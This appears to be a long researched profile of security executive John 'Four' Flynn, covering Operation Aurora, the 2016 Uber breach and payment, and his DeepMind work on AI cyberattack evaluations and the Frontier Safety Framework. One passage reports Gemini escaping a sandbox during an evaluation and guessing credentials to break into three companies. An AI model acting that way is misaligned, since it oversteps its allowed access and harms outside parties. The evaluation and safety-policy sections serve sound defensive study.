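# Four Flynn: A Security Career from Google to Google DeepMind

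## Career and posts from 2005 to the present

John Flynn, known as Four, is a security engineer and manager. Since May 2024 he has been vice president of security at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models. He first worked at Google from 2005 to 2011, then spent most of the next 13 years at Facebook, Uber and Amazon. At Uber and Amazon he was a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. His group at Google detected the Operation Aurora intrusion in 2009, and at Uber he led the technical response to the 2016 theft of data about 57 million riders and drivers. At DeepMind he has worked on measuring how much AI helps attackers and on CodeMender, an AI system that repairs flaws in software.

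Most public information about Flynn's career comes from him, either directly or through biographies printed by conference organisers and interviewers. The best single account is the written statement he submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in February 2018, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs* (2019). The statement is the better guide where it disagrees with the biographies, because knowingly making a false statement to Congress can be a crime, whereas inflating a job title in a speaker's biography carries no such risk.

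### Education and the first years at Google

Flynn's parents were Peace Corps volunteers and diplomats for USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which probably explains why he spent part of his childhood in Nairobi, Liberia and Sri Lanka. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, about a year into his present job, he traced his choice of career to that childhood and to computers. He got his first computer at 13, and would spend all day and night teaching himself to code and soldering on parts so that it could run more demanding games. He also had little physical safety as a child, and remembers tear gas in the playground and somebody burning down his school.

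He studied computer engineering at the University of Minnesota and then joined the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer programme. He spent more than two years in Belize, where he helped lead a programme that gave teachers access to computers and taught classes on information security. He then worked full time as a security engineer at George Washington University while taking night classes for a master's degree in computer science. Black Hat's 2012 speaker biography, *John Flynn*, adds that the degree was from the same university and also covered "information assurance", an older name for much of what is now called information security. Neither account dates these steps, but he places them before his time at Google, and so before 2005.

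At Google, Flynn led the security operations team and worked on intrusion detection, which means watching systems and networks for signs that an attacker has got past defenses such as passwords and firewalls. Black Hat calls him the founder and lead architect of Google's intrusion detection group and credits the group with detecting Aurora in December 2009.

In his Senate statement, Flynn described himself as an information security manager at Google and did not mention founding anything. A manager can found a group, so the two accounts are compatible, but the founding claim rests on the biography. International Business Times, which interviewed him while he was at Uber, repeats the claim, including the biography's adjective "innovative". It most likely copied the same text, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

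### Facebook, Uber and Amazon

Flynn left Google in 2011 and was at Facebook by 2012. Sources differ on his title there. Flynn told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had been an information security director, and SecurityWeek gives the same title. Black Hat lists him as a security engineer, and International Business Times calls him head of infrastructure security. Courthouse News, in a report on testimony about the Uber breach, calls him an "information security officer", which could easily be mistaken for chief information security officer (CISO).

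These titles can be reconciled. The Black Hat biography dates from early in his time at Facebook, while the other sources cover the whole of it, so he may have risen from engineer to director, with infrastructure security as the area he directed. This is a guess, but if it is right, the sources are wrong at most about the wording of his titles, and there is no reason to think he was ever Facebook's CISO.

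During these years he also advised a presidential campaign. The 2012 biography mentions only "a prominent political campaign" and an unnamed venture capital firm. International Business Times later identified the campaign as Barack Obama's and listed him as a board member of a body called the Future of Automotive Security Technology.

Flynn became Uber's CISO in July 2015, one of several people who followed Joe Sullivan, Uber's new chief security officer, from Facebook. One of them later testified that so many had made the move that colleagues called them "Fubers", Courthouse News reported. At many companies the CISO is the most senior person in security, but at Uber Flynn reported to Sullivan. *Uber Security Head Warns Staff After Latest Tracking Controversy* (Roberts and Kokalitcheva, 2016) therefore somewhat overstated his position by calling him the head of security.

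He still ran a large operation. By early 2018 his team had more than 100 people, and he gave the senators a plain account of what such a team is for. All complex software contains bugs, meaning mistakes that programmers did not intend to write. Some bugs are also vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use, for example to reach confidential data. Programmers change the code all the time, so new vulnerabilities keep appearing however many the team removes. His team therefore worked at several stages:

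- it controlled who could reach Uber's systems
- it took part in planning new products, so that security was in the design from the start
- it audited and tested code, during development and afterwards
- it monitored for threats
- it patched systems and software when someone reported a vulnerability

When an attacker got through, the team began incident response, which means confirming an intrusion, finding how it happened, ending it and repairing the damage. In 2015 Flynn's team also started a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities under set rules.

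Flynn's job also came to include privacy. In an interview with Barker (2019), *Uber's CISO reveals lessons learned from breaches*, he described what he called privacy engineering. Usually, lawyers and security staff tell a product team what it must not do, and the product team works out how to comply. Flynn wanted his engineers to build tools in advance and run them themselves, so that a product team could connect its service to them.

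Before anyone wrote code, a product team described its plans in a design document, and security staff reviewed it and suggested which of their tools would help. Once the product was live, automated checks looked for security problems each time somebody changed it. Flynn justified the automation by saying that modern software companies change their systems constantly, whereas older ones might have spent six months building a system before launching it. A single review at launch would miss nearly all later changes. Barker's article relies on Flynn's own account of how well this worked at Uber and gives no measurements.

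Flynn left Uber in July 2020, five years after he arrived. SecurityWeek's *New CISO Hires at Uber, Square, SailPoint* then listed him as "CISO at Amazon", which overstates the job a little, because Amazon had several CISOs, each for a part of the company. CRN's *AWS Gets New CISO As Stephen Schmidt Takes Amazon.com Role*, from early 2022, lists Flynn as CISO of Amazon's consumer business. Lakshmi Hanspal was CISO for devices, and CJ Moses was taking over as CISO of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. Amazon then combined its security teams, which had been more separate, into one organisation under Stephen Schmidt, partly so that they would share tools and follow the same standards. Flynn began reporting to Schmidt.

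Consumer was still a very large part of Amazon. Chief executive Andy Jassy later announced that the business had become Worldwide Amazon Stores. The team that protects it today covers online retail, customer service, warehouses and delivery, payments, physical shops and healthcare, according to Amazon's *Stores Security*. Flynn's remit may not have matched that list exactly, since the description is more recent than his time there and does not name him. His start and end dates at Amazon are also uncertain, but he held the post for less than four years, sometime between July 2020 and May 2024.

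### The post at Google DeepMind

Flynn returned to Google in May 2024 to join DeepMind, which had not been part of the company when he left. DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain division in April 2023.

He told SecurityWeek that he joined DeepMind because he had always wanted to help people with his work. He said security work clearly helps an employer, but security jobs that benefit humanity at large are harder to find. He called AI "the most important technology that's been introduced to humanity in a long time" and said he "just had to drop everything and do it" because he thought there were many open questions about making AI safe and considered DeepMind the best place to work on them.

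Any new executive might say something similar, though Flynn's years in the Peace Corps make it more believable from him than from most. The interviewer asked whether he saw a conflict between AI and human rights, which Flynn lists among his interests. He declined to comment on any conflict, but said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, is coming, that many people are working on it, and that he would feel good about helping to make it as safe as possible. People who work on safety at AI companies often make this argument. It assumes that AGI will arrive whether or not they take part, and that they can change how it arrives. Flynn asserted the first assumption and expressed hope about the second, but he and the interviewer did not discuss either further.

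The best advice Flynn ever received was that a leader's job is to hire the best people and make sure they have the context they need to do their work. He has often seen leaders recruit talented people but keep the relevant information in their own heads, so he makes a point of passing it down. He considers humility the most important quality in a CISO, because AI security still has many unknowns and he has watched overconfident leaders misjudge which solutions were any good. He also thinks the field has lost some of the curiosity it had when he started, when people spent nights and weekends learning how to break things.

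Flynn considers himself a technical CISO, an engineer who can talk to developers about what they are trying to build. He does not call himself a scientist, though he has scientists on his team and taught himself much of what he knows about AI. His work differs from his earlier jobs partly because AI models are probabilistic, so the same prompt to the same model can produce two different answers. A defence that stops an attack on an ordinary program once will usually stop the identical attack again, but when a model passes a test, that is weaker evidence that it will pass the same test later. Flynn said this calls for different ways of thinking about defence.

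His title varies. SecurityWeek calls him vice president of "Security and Privacy" in its headline and of "security" in the text. Fortune (2026) used the longer form on 18 June 2026. Since SecurityWeek uses both in one article, the shorter form is probably an abbreviation, and the difference does not imply that his responsibilities grew.

DeepMind's job advertisements give some idea of the work. The laboratory described its security and risk group as "new and growing" in Google DeepMind's *Strategy & Operations Senior Manager, Security & Risk Operations*, and wanted its first US-based member of the group's strategy and operations team, to concentrate on research areas such as robotics and science. Another advertisement, from Google DeepMind, was for a product manager in agent security. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, files or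 a command line. The manager was to plan defences against three threats:

- prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into what a model reads
- distillation, in which outsiders train their own model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copy some of its abilities
- deliberate misuse of the model

The same manager would also work on "AGI Control", which broadly means keeping very capable systems within set limits. Neither advertisement mentions Flynn, and the second job may not be on his team.

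Flynn has spoken about the security of AI agents. Companies usually set permissions by role, so a systems administrator has more access than a receptionist. Some firms now want to give each agent the same access as the employee it works for. Flynn told Fortune that this approach can quickly break down, because as more work is automated, it gets harder to tell whom an agent is working for. If one agent assigns another a job shared by three departments, for instance, it isn't obvious which employee's permissions the second agent should have.

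His post also includes longer-term safety work. With three colleagues, including the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg, he co-wrote *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind article on preparing for AGI. The article treats AGI as possible within the coming years.

The boundary between Flynn's responsibilities and those of the rest of Google is harder to define. Google has a central engineering team for privacy, safety and security under another vice president, Evan Kotsovinos. That team detects threats, combats abuse, protects users' data and builds AI security technology, according to Sofia Forum's *Evan Kotsovinos*. As described, its work overlaps with Flynn's field in at least two areas, AI security and privacy.

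A third vice president, Heather Adkins, runs security engineering. In September 2026 she spoke for Google about Gemini breaking into three other companies' systems earlier that year. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, quotes her explaining that during a standard evaluation the model had guessed credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test". So someone outside DeepMind spoke for Google about at least one incident with a DeepMind model, though this is weak evidence of who does the work.

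### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since its founding, handed over daily operations and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took charge of the laboratory and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The messages to staff published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) mention neither Flynn nor any change to security.

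Google also moved the laboratory's 90-person AI responsibility team into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported concern that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

Fortune's June article, published seven weeks before the change of leadership, is the last confirmation that Flynn held his post. In October 2026 Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an account of safety and security work on its new model. Anca Dragan had been Flynn's co-author on the AGI article the year before, but this time her co-author was Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security researcher. Companies assign bylines for many reasons, so the absence of Flynn's name does not indicate that he had left.

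## The intrusions at Google in 2009 and Uber in 2016

### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009 Google found that attackers had broken into its corporate network. The campaign, which the security company McAfee named Operation Aurora, also hit other large companies. Android Authority's summary of *Hacking Google*, Google's documentary series about its security teams, dates the discovery to 14 December, when Heather Adkins and others in the security department noticed an odd message to an employee. It looked like ordinary phishing, an attempt to trick the reader into opening something harmful.

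The New York Times reported a few months later that the intrusion began with an instant message to an employee in China. The employee clicked a link to a website that gave the attackers control of the computer. They used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed, known as a zero-day. From there they got into the computers of developers at Google's headquarters, and then into a store of source code. According to the newspaper, they took code for the system that handles logins to Gmail and other services. That did not give them anyone's password, but they could study the code for vulnerabilities.

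Google disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010, about four weeks after discovering it. David Drummond, its chief legal officer, wrote that the attack came from China and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that they mainly wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said they had largely failed, reaching only two accounts and seeing subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any emails. Google also announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China, even if that meant closing its business there.

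The start date of the attacks is less clear. Chronicle's *Meet Google's Detection and Response Team in Hacking Google*, a post from Google's security business, dates them to June 2009. If Google was already a target then, it took up to six months to detect the attack. But the post also gives the date of a 2021 North Korean operation as "January 2001", so its other dates may be unreliable.

According to Black Hat, Flynn founded the group behind the detection. According to his biography for the RSA Conference, another large security event, he contributed to the detection and the response, which is a weaker claim. The two are compatible, since someone who builds a detection system has contributed to whatever it catches.

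There is little independent support for the bolder version. Android Authority names Adkins and "others from the department", who may or may not include Flynn. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* describes the Aurora episode without naming anyone. Flynn managed security operations at Google at the time, so he very likely had some part in the response.

### BeyondCorp and zero trust

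After Aurora, Google redesigned how its employees reach internal systems. Suppose an engineer wants to open the company's list of unfixed bugs from a laptop. In a traditional company, the laptop is either in the office or connected to it by a VPN, an encrypted link that makes a distant machine part of the internal network. The server holding the list accepts the request because it comes from inside that network, perhaps after asking for a password. But an attacker who takes over any machine on the network also counts as inside, which is roughly how one employee's computer in China could become a route to developers in California.

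Under zero trust, being on the company network gives a user no extra access. In BeyondCorp, Google's version, the engineer's requests go to a gateway that applies the same rules to each one, whether it comes from an office or a café. The gateway checks a certificate on the laptop to confirm that it belongs to the company, and looks up whether its software is up to date. It confirms who the engineer is through a login with a second factor, such as a physical security key. Then it applies the rules for the application and passes the request on only if this person may use the application from this device.

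An attacker with only the engineer's password would fail because the request would come from the wrong device. Zero trust does more to limit intrusions than to prevent them, though, because an attacker who fully controlled the laptop might pass every check but could then reach only what that engineer can reach.

The claim that Flynn cofounded BeyondCorp is harder to support than the claim about Aurora. He could have done so before leaving Google in 2011, but Google did not publish its first paper on BeyondCorp, by Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer, until 2014. Black Hat's biography credits Flynn with having "pioneered innovative approaches to Enterprise IT Security", which could mean BeyondCorp before it had a public name, or something else. SecurityWeek's long profile of him mentions neither BeyondCorp nor Aurora. Several people could honestly call themselves cofounders of an internal project, and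 Flynn may well be one of them, but these sources don't establish that he is.

### The 2012 talk on intrusion detection

Flynn's views on detection are better documented than his role in it. In July 2012, after moving to Facebook, he gave an hour-long talk at the Black Hat security conference. Black Hat's *Intrusion Detection Along the Kill Chain* (2012), the abstract for the talk, calls the field "a complete failure" and most commercial products worthless against sophisticated attackers.

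Dark Reading's *Black Hat Researcher* (2012), an interview with Flynn before the talk, cites some evidence for this from that year's data breach report by the telecoms company Verizon. Attackers often stole data within hours, but their victims found out weeks or months later. Companies were also more likely to find an intruder by going through logs by hand than from an alert.

Flynn blamed the way companies used their systems as well as the systems themselves. They would install a detection tool, switch off every rule that made too much noise, and expect the remaining rules to alert someone when a real attacker arrived. He ranked security data from 10, for records nobody could act on, to 1, for an alert that calls in everyone. Companies collected huge amounts of level 10 data and wanted level 1 alerts, but ignored everything in between. An unusual change to the registry, where Windows keeps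 its settings, was level 5. Most such changes are innocent, so a single one is a poor reason to raise an alarm, but it can still be a useful clue.

To combine the clues, Flynn used the "kill chain", or attack chain, a model that DeepMind has since used to evaluate AI. Three researchers at Lockheed Martin, Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin, had divided an intrusion into seven stages. Tripwire's *Intrusion Detection and the Kill Chain*, by someone who attended the talk, lists them:

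1. reconnaissance, or choosing and researching a target
2. weaponisation, or building harmful code into something like a PDF
3. delivery, for example by email
4. exploitation, when the code runs, through a vulnerability or because the user falls for a trick
5. installation of a back door, so that the attacker can return
6. command and control, when the infected machine contacts the attacker for instructions
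7. actions on objectives, such as copying data out

Flynn proposed labelling each event with its stage and looking for events that line up into an attack. To see why this could work, suppose a company has 20,000 laptops. On any given day, 1 in 100 of them receives a suspicious email, 1 in 100 has an odd registry change, and 1 in 100 connects to an unfamiliar server. Alerting on any one of these alone would produce 200 false alarms a day. If the three are independent, all of them will occur on the same laptop on the same day by chance about once in 50 days. In practice they aren't independent, since installing a new program can change the registry and open new connections, so the gain would be smaller.

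Tripwire's reviewer liked the talk but worried that people would set up alerts for "a whole bunch of crazy events". Earlier systems that did this produced so much useless information that companies eventually turned them off. The reviewer preferred to concentrate on a few telling signs, such as new user accounts. Flynn's scheme partly addresses this concern, because collecting an event is different from alerting on it. But somebody still has to do most of the work, which is writing and tuning the rules that combine the events.

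Mike Lloyd, chief technology officer of the security company RedSeal Networks, told Dark Reading that attack chain analysis was a good second step, but that many businesses would gain more from basics such as stronger passwords and authentication. The intrusion at Uber four years later somewhat supports his view.

### The breach at Uber

On 14 November 2016 an anonymous person emailed Uber's security team, claimed to have the company's data and demanded a six-figure sum. Flynn had been CISO for 16 months. The fullest account of the response comes from Flynn's statement and a letter from Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017, both in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record. Both men spoke for Uber, which had an interest in appearing competent.

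Flynn told the senators that because such emails are very often hoaxes, the team first asked for a sample of the data and confirmed that it was real. The team then traced the data to backup files in S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. Opening those files required a credential, in effect a secret key, and an Uber programmer had left one in code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Anyone who could read that code could copy the key and download the backups.

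The code was in a private area for Uber's engineers, according to Flynn. Justin Brookman of Consumers Union, a consumer advocacy group, told the same hearing that the credential appeared to have been publicly accessible for some time, which would have been worse. Later evidence favours Flynn. *Vasile Mereacre testifies against former Uber security chief in criminal trial* (Dissent, 2022) recounts the testimony of one of the two intruders. Mereacre and Brandon Glover got into GitHub with stolen email addresses and passwords, a method they had copied from online forums. They would not have needed stolen logins to read a public page. They had no particular company in mind when they started, and settled on Uber because its security was lax.

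Flynn's team replaced the Amazon credential and set up multifactor authentication on GitHub. They closed the point of entry within 24 hours, and as far as Uber knows the intruders had no access after 15 November. Later the company stopped using GitHub except for public material such as open source code. It also introduced credentials that expire automatically, and limited the network addresses from which its automated accounts could reach Amazon.

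Uber responded quickly, but it had not detected the intrusion itself. The intruders first got in on 13 October, a month before the email, and the company found out because they asked for money. Flynn had complained about this kind of failure in 2012. In fairness to his theory, intruders with a valid key leave few traces along the attack chain, because they need neither a harmful PDF nor a back door. But a second factor on GitHub would probably have stopped them. Uber already used multifactor authentication for individual employees' Amazon accounts but had not extended it to GitHub.

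Mandiant, a security company that Uber hired in 2017, found that the files covered about 57 million riders and drivers, 25 million of them in the United States. Nearly all the records included a name, email address and mobile number. About 600,000 included a driver's licence number, and some included the location where the user signed up or a scrambled password. Mandiant found no sign that the intruders had downloaded trip histories, card numbers or Social Security numbers.

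### The payment and the year of silence

Joe Sullivan, Flynn's boss, ran the overall response, and Flynn led the technical work. Sullivan and others handled attribution, which meant identifying the intruders. Flynn told the senators that he was not actively involved in identifying the two men or in dealing with them afterwards. The attribution team traced one to Canada and the other to Florida, and had them sign assurances that they had destroyed the data. In December 2016 Uber paid the two men a total of $100,000 through HackerOne, the company that hosted its bug bounty programme.

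Unlike ordinary bounty recipients, the two intruders had downloaded the data and demanded money for it, and they received about 60 times the average payment. Uber had tested its bounty programme privately with about 200 researchers before opening it to the public in March 2016. By February 2018 the programme had helped to fix more than 800 vulnerabilities for about $1.3 million, or roughly $1,600 each. One of the researchers had shown that an attacker could run commands on a machine in Uber's data centre, which might have exposed users' data.

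Uber had a strong motive to call the payment a bounty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating the company's security after a smaller breach in 2014. According to the Justice Department, Sullivan had testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016, ten days before the email arrived.

Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who worked on the response, later testified about it, as Courthouse News reported in *Fired Uber attorney testifies against ex-security chief in trial*. Clark said that once the team knew about the licence numbers, "we were in reporting land". But if the incident counted as a bug bounty, Uber would not have to report it as a breach, and he remembered Sullivan asking "how can we fit this into bug bounty". In a couple of hours, Clark came up with a legal theory under which Uber would retroactively treat the intruders as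 its own agents. He then drafted a nondisclosure agreement, and the final version contained a false promise that the intruders had not taken any data. Clark testified that Sullivan had made that change, though the defence questioned this.

Uber told regulators and the public about the intrusion on 21 November 2017, a year and a week after the email. Google had taken four weeks to announce Aurora.

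### Flynn's testimony and the objection about incentives

Flynn appeared before the Senate subcommittee on 6 February 2018. He conceded that "it was wrong not to disclose the breach earlier", and added that a bug bounty programme is not an appropriate way to deal with extortion. He said Uber had started to involve more people in decisions about incidents and to inform law enforcement right away.

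He also partly defended the payment, saying that its main purpose was to protect customers' data and that using the bounty programme had helped Uber identify the intruders and get their assurances. The claim about identification is plausible, because HackerOne's chief executive, Marten Mickos, told the same hearing that anyone it pays must submit identifying information and tax forms. The assurances are less reliable, because nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone and the men who gave them had just committed extortion. Still, as of December 2017, Uber had seen no evidence of fraud or misuse.

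Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's first bug bounties and now ran Luta Security, objected to the incentives the payment created. She distinguished between "paying $10,000 for a bug and paying $100,000 for a breach". Someone who finds a hole in a company's defences can report it with minimal proof and collect a modest bounty, or download everything and demand far more money. If companies pay for the stolen data and call the payment a bounty, they make data theft more profitable than honest research and make it look legitimate. So even if the payment protected Uber's customers, it may have put other companies' customers at greater risk. Flynn's defence does not address this risk, because it concerns only Uber's own data.

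They also disagreed about who the intruders were. Flynn called them "fundamentally different" from legitimate researchers, which suggests that paying them would not corrupt the honest ones. Moussouris thought that attack and defence draw on the same skills, so what each side pays affects which one people choose. Mickos submitted a HackerOne survey of more than 1,000 hackers that gives Flynn some support, since profit was only the fourth most common motive. But HackerOne earns its money from bug bounties, and a survey of hackers like these is a poor guide to people tempted by extortion. Moussouris has the better argument on this point, because her worry only requires that some people respond to money.

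She also worried that bounties were producing more people who find bugs but not more who fix them. She argued that if bounties pay too well, companies will run short of developers and testers willing to take ordinary jobs. Bounty hunters in many countries could already earn more than software developers.

### Sullivan's trial

Senator Richard Blumenthal told the 2018 hearing that the payment was "almost a form of obstruction of justice". In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony (Carpenter, 2022, *Did a former Uber executive's conviction just make the CISO job harder?*). He was sentenced to three years' probation, according to the Justice Department. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld both convictions (McKeown, 2025, *USA v. Sullivan*), and the Supreme Court declined on 29 June 2026 to hear a further appeal (*Order List*,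 2026).

Mereacre and Glover had pleaded guilty in 2019. Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement in July 2022. Sidley's *White Collar* (2022) attributes the agreement partly to the new management's prompt investigation and disclosure.

At the trial, Clark recalled Sullivan and Flynn "saying they needed to discuss the FTC offline". This is the most direct evidence connecting Flynn to anything beyond the technical work, but it is weak. Clark testified in exchange for immunity and admitted that he had lied to the lawyers who investigated the breach for Uber. Even if he remembered the remark correctly, it shows only that Flynn knew the FTC investigation was relevant, not what he thought Uber should do about it.

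Sullivan's lawyer, David Angeli, argued that some 30 other people had known of the breach, as IT Brew's *Trial of former Uber exec could have ramifications for every CISO* (2022) reported. Flynn was certainly one of them, and he probably knew about the licence numbers early, since his experts were on the team that worked out what the intruders had taken. He could have pressed for disclosure at the time, and his Senate statement does not mention that he did. But Clark described the decision as one that Sullivan and the top executives made among themselves. Khosrowshahi wrote in 2017 that Uber had fired two employees who had led the response and failed to disclose the breach; they were Sullivan and Clark.

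## Measuring how much AI helps attackers

In 2012 Flynn used the seven stages of the attack chain, from reconnaissance to actions on objectives, to sort a company's security alerts. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with seven colleagues at DeepMind, uses the same stages to sort tests of AI models. The aim was to find out which parts of an attack AI makes easier, so that defenders would know where to spend their effort.

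AI companies were already testing their models' hacking skills, mostly with capture-the-flag challenges. In these, the model has to find a hidden string, the flag, usually by breaking into a small practice system. They are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. But if a model does very well at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code, it isn't obvious what a hospital's security team should do differently.

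### The argument from cost

The paper's central argument is economic. Some stages of an attack have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills, so the most complex attacks have mostly come from well-funded groups. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. If AI does much of that work, more people can afford the attack, and groups that could already afford it can attack more often.

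AI helps attackers much less with stages that already took little time or effort. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, including 60 to find a vulnerability and one to send emails. AI that halves the search time saves 30 days, while AI that sends the emails instantly saves one. Yet AI could still score higher on a test of sending emails than on a test of finding vulnerabilities.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. They propose to track the price of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, the way statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods.

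### From a basket of attacks to a score

To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, along with records of major incidents. They chose seven types of attack, based on how common and damaging each was and how much AI seemed likely to help:

- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service until it stops working
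- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants harmful code in a web page that other people open

The 12,000 attempts seem to come mainly from known hacking groups using Gemini. If so, the sample leaves out attackers who used other companies' models and attackers Google failed to recognise, who probably include the most careful ones.

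Phishing is a good example of the remaining three steps. The researchers looked for bottlenecks, the points that give an attacker the most trouble. For phishing, they listed gathering information about the target, creating a harmful attachment or link, and delivering it.

Next they took 50 challenges aimed at the bottlenecks from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs. Since the challenges were unpublished, a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The ones on gathering information and writing malware are the most relevant to phishing. The last step was to run a model through the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which would be higher for a model that saved attackers more.

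Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, the model tested, succeeded 11.11% of the time at gathering information and 30% of the time at developing malware. At those rates, it would have helped a phisher more with the malicious attachment than with the research. But none of the challenge groups measured whether a person would believe the email. This is a serious gap, because real attackers in Google's data were already asking AI to make their scam emails more persuasive.

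### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools. It then had 30 turns and could run one command in each. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges.

| Difficulty | What the challenge requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Using a common vulnerability in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
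| Medium | Several steps, such as combining vulnerabilities | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and difficult implementation | 1 of 12 |

The model succeeded most often at operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is behind an attack), at 40%, and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities, at 6.25%. These percentages come from very few challenges. If each challenge belongs to one skill only, the only split that fits all the figures is 6 of 15 for operational security, 3 of 10 for malware, 1 of 9 for information gathering and 1 of 16 for exploitation, where one more success would have doubled the rate.

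Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing evaluations neglect evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in), where AI shows significant potential. Another explanation they offered for the 40% is that the model often made simple syntax errors, and the operational security challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. Those challenges may also have been easier in general. The paper doesn't rule this out, because it gives results by skill and by difficulty but not by both together.

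Overall, they judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), which announced the work, extended this judgment to "present-day AI models" in general, with the qualification "in isolation". That was a broad generalization from tests of one model, especially one from Google's lighter and cheaper Flash line.

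### Success rates and costs

The cost estimates in the paper's appendix are for human attackers. Ten offensive security experts at Google studied thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated how many days and how much money each stage would take a median Google security expert working without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

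Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took about 36% of the resources on average. It cost about $207,000 on average, or five months of the expert's salary. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and took 19%. Exploitation took just under 10%. These averages are fragile. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. For six of the attacks, only one expert made an initial estimate, and a second expert then commented on it.

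The paper estimates the cost of attacks without AI, but not with it. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measuring how often the AI succeeded, how long it took, how much skill its user needed and how easily it could repeat a task on many targets, but they reported only the success rates. Readers can't calculate the saving by subtraction, because the experts estimated the cost of historical attacks, while Gemini attempted practice challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues inferred the "potential cost reduction" in their heat map from the test scores.

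This inference could be wrong in either direction. Suppose an AI attempt costs $1 and works one time in 16. Each success then costs $16 on average, far less than a day of an expert's time, despite the low success rate. But this average applies only if the failures are random. If the model fails at the same challenge every time because it can't find the right approach, retrying won't help. Against a real company, each failure may also alert the defenders.

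A high score at one stage can mislead too, because the other stages still cost money. In the average attack the experts priced, free weaponisation would leave about 64% of the cost in place. But that figure assumes the attacker is already an expert. For an amateur who could not otherwise have built the weapon, AI might remove the main barrier.

The paper's argument about cost is plausible, and focusing on bottlenecks is better than reporting a single hacking score. But the paper does not test whether AI lowers the cost of attacks.

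### The Frontier Safety Framework and what Flynn signed

The Frontier Safety Framework is DeepMind's policy for acting on results like these. It sets capability thresholds for severe risks and the protections to apply when a model reaches them. The main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. For cyberattacks, this level is the minimum set of abilities that could let a model do severe harm if Google took no precautions.

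Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the policy, also includes alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If the model has reached the critical level for misuse, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before a general release and explain why the risk is acceptable in a safety case, a structured argument that others can check. It must also consider whether it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) well enough, because anyone who steals them can remove most of the safeguards.

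Flynn's name appears on several of the public documents from 2025:

- Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from February, has no byline. It credits five people with developing version 2 and lists Flynn among nine who led the work.
- On 2 April he signed two posts, the announcement of the evaluation paper, as first author, and the article on a responsible path to AGI.
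- On 22 September he was first author of the announcement of version 3, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

These bylines show that he publicly supported the policy, though not which parts he wrote. In the AGI article, Dragan and colleagues called restricting access to dangerous capabilities, including those that enable cyberattacks, a key part of DeepMind's strategy. Version 3 added a critical level for harmful manipulation. It also did more to address models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down, and extended safety case reviews to large internal uses of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

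For cyber capabilities, version 3.1 requires safeguards against misuse only when Google deploys a model externally. That makes sense if the danger is a malicious customer, but less sense if it is a malicious employee or the model itself. Google also added lower "tracked" levels in that version to catch less extreme risks sooner, but none for cyber.

Google may also take other companies' models into account, reasoning that releasing a model probably adds little risk if an equally capable one with few safeguards is already public. That may be true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind had recognised a version of this problem in February 2025, when it wrote that one developer's security does much less good if the others don't match it.

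### Capabilities since early 2025

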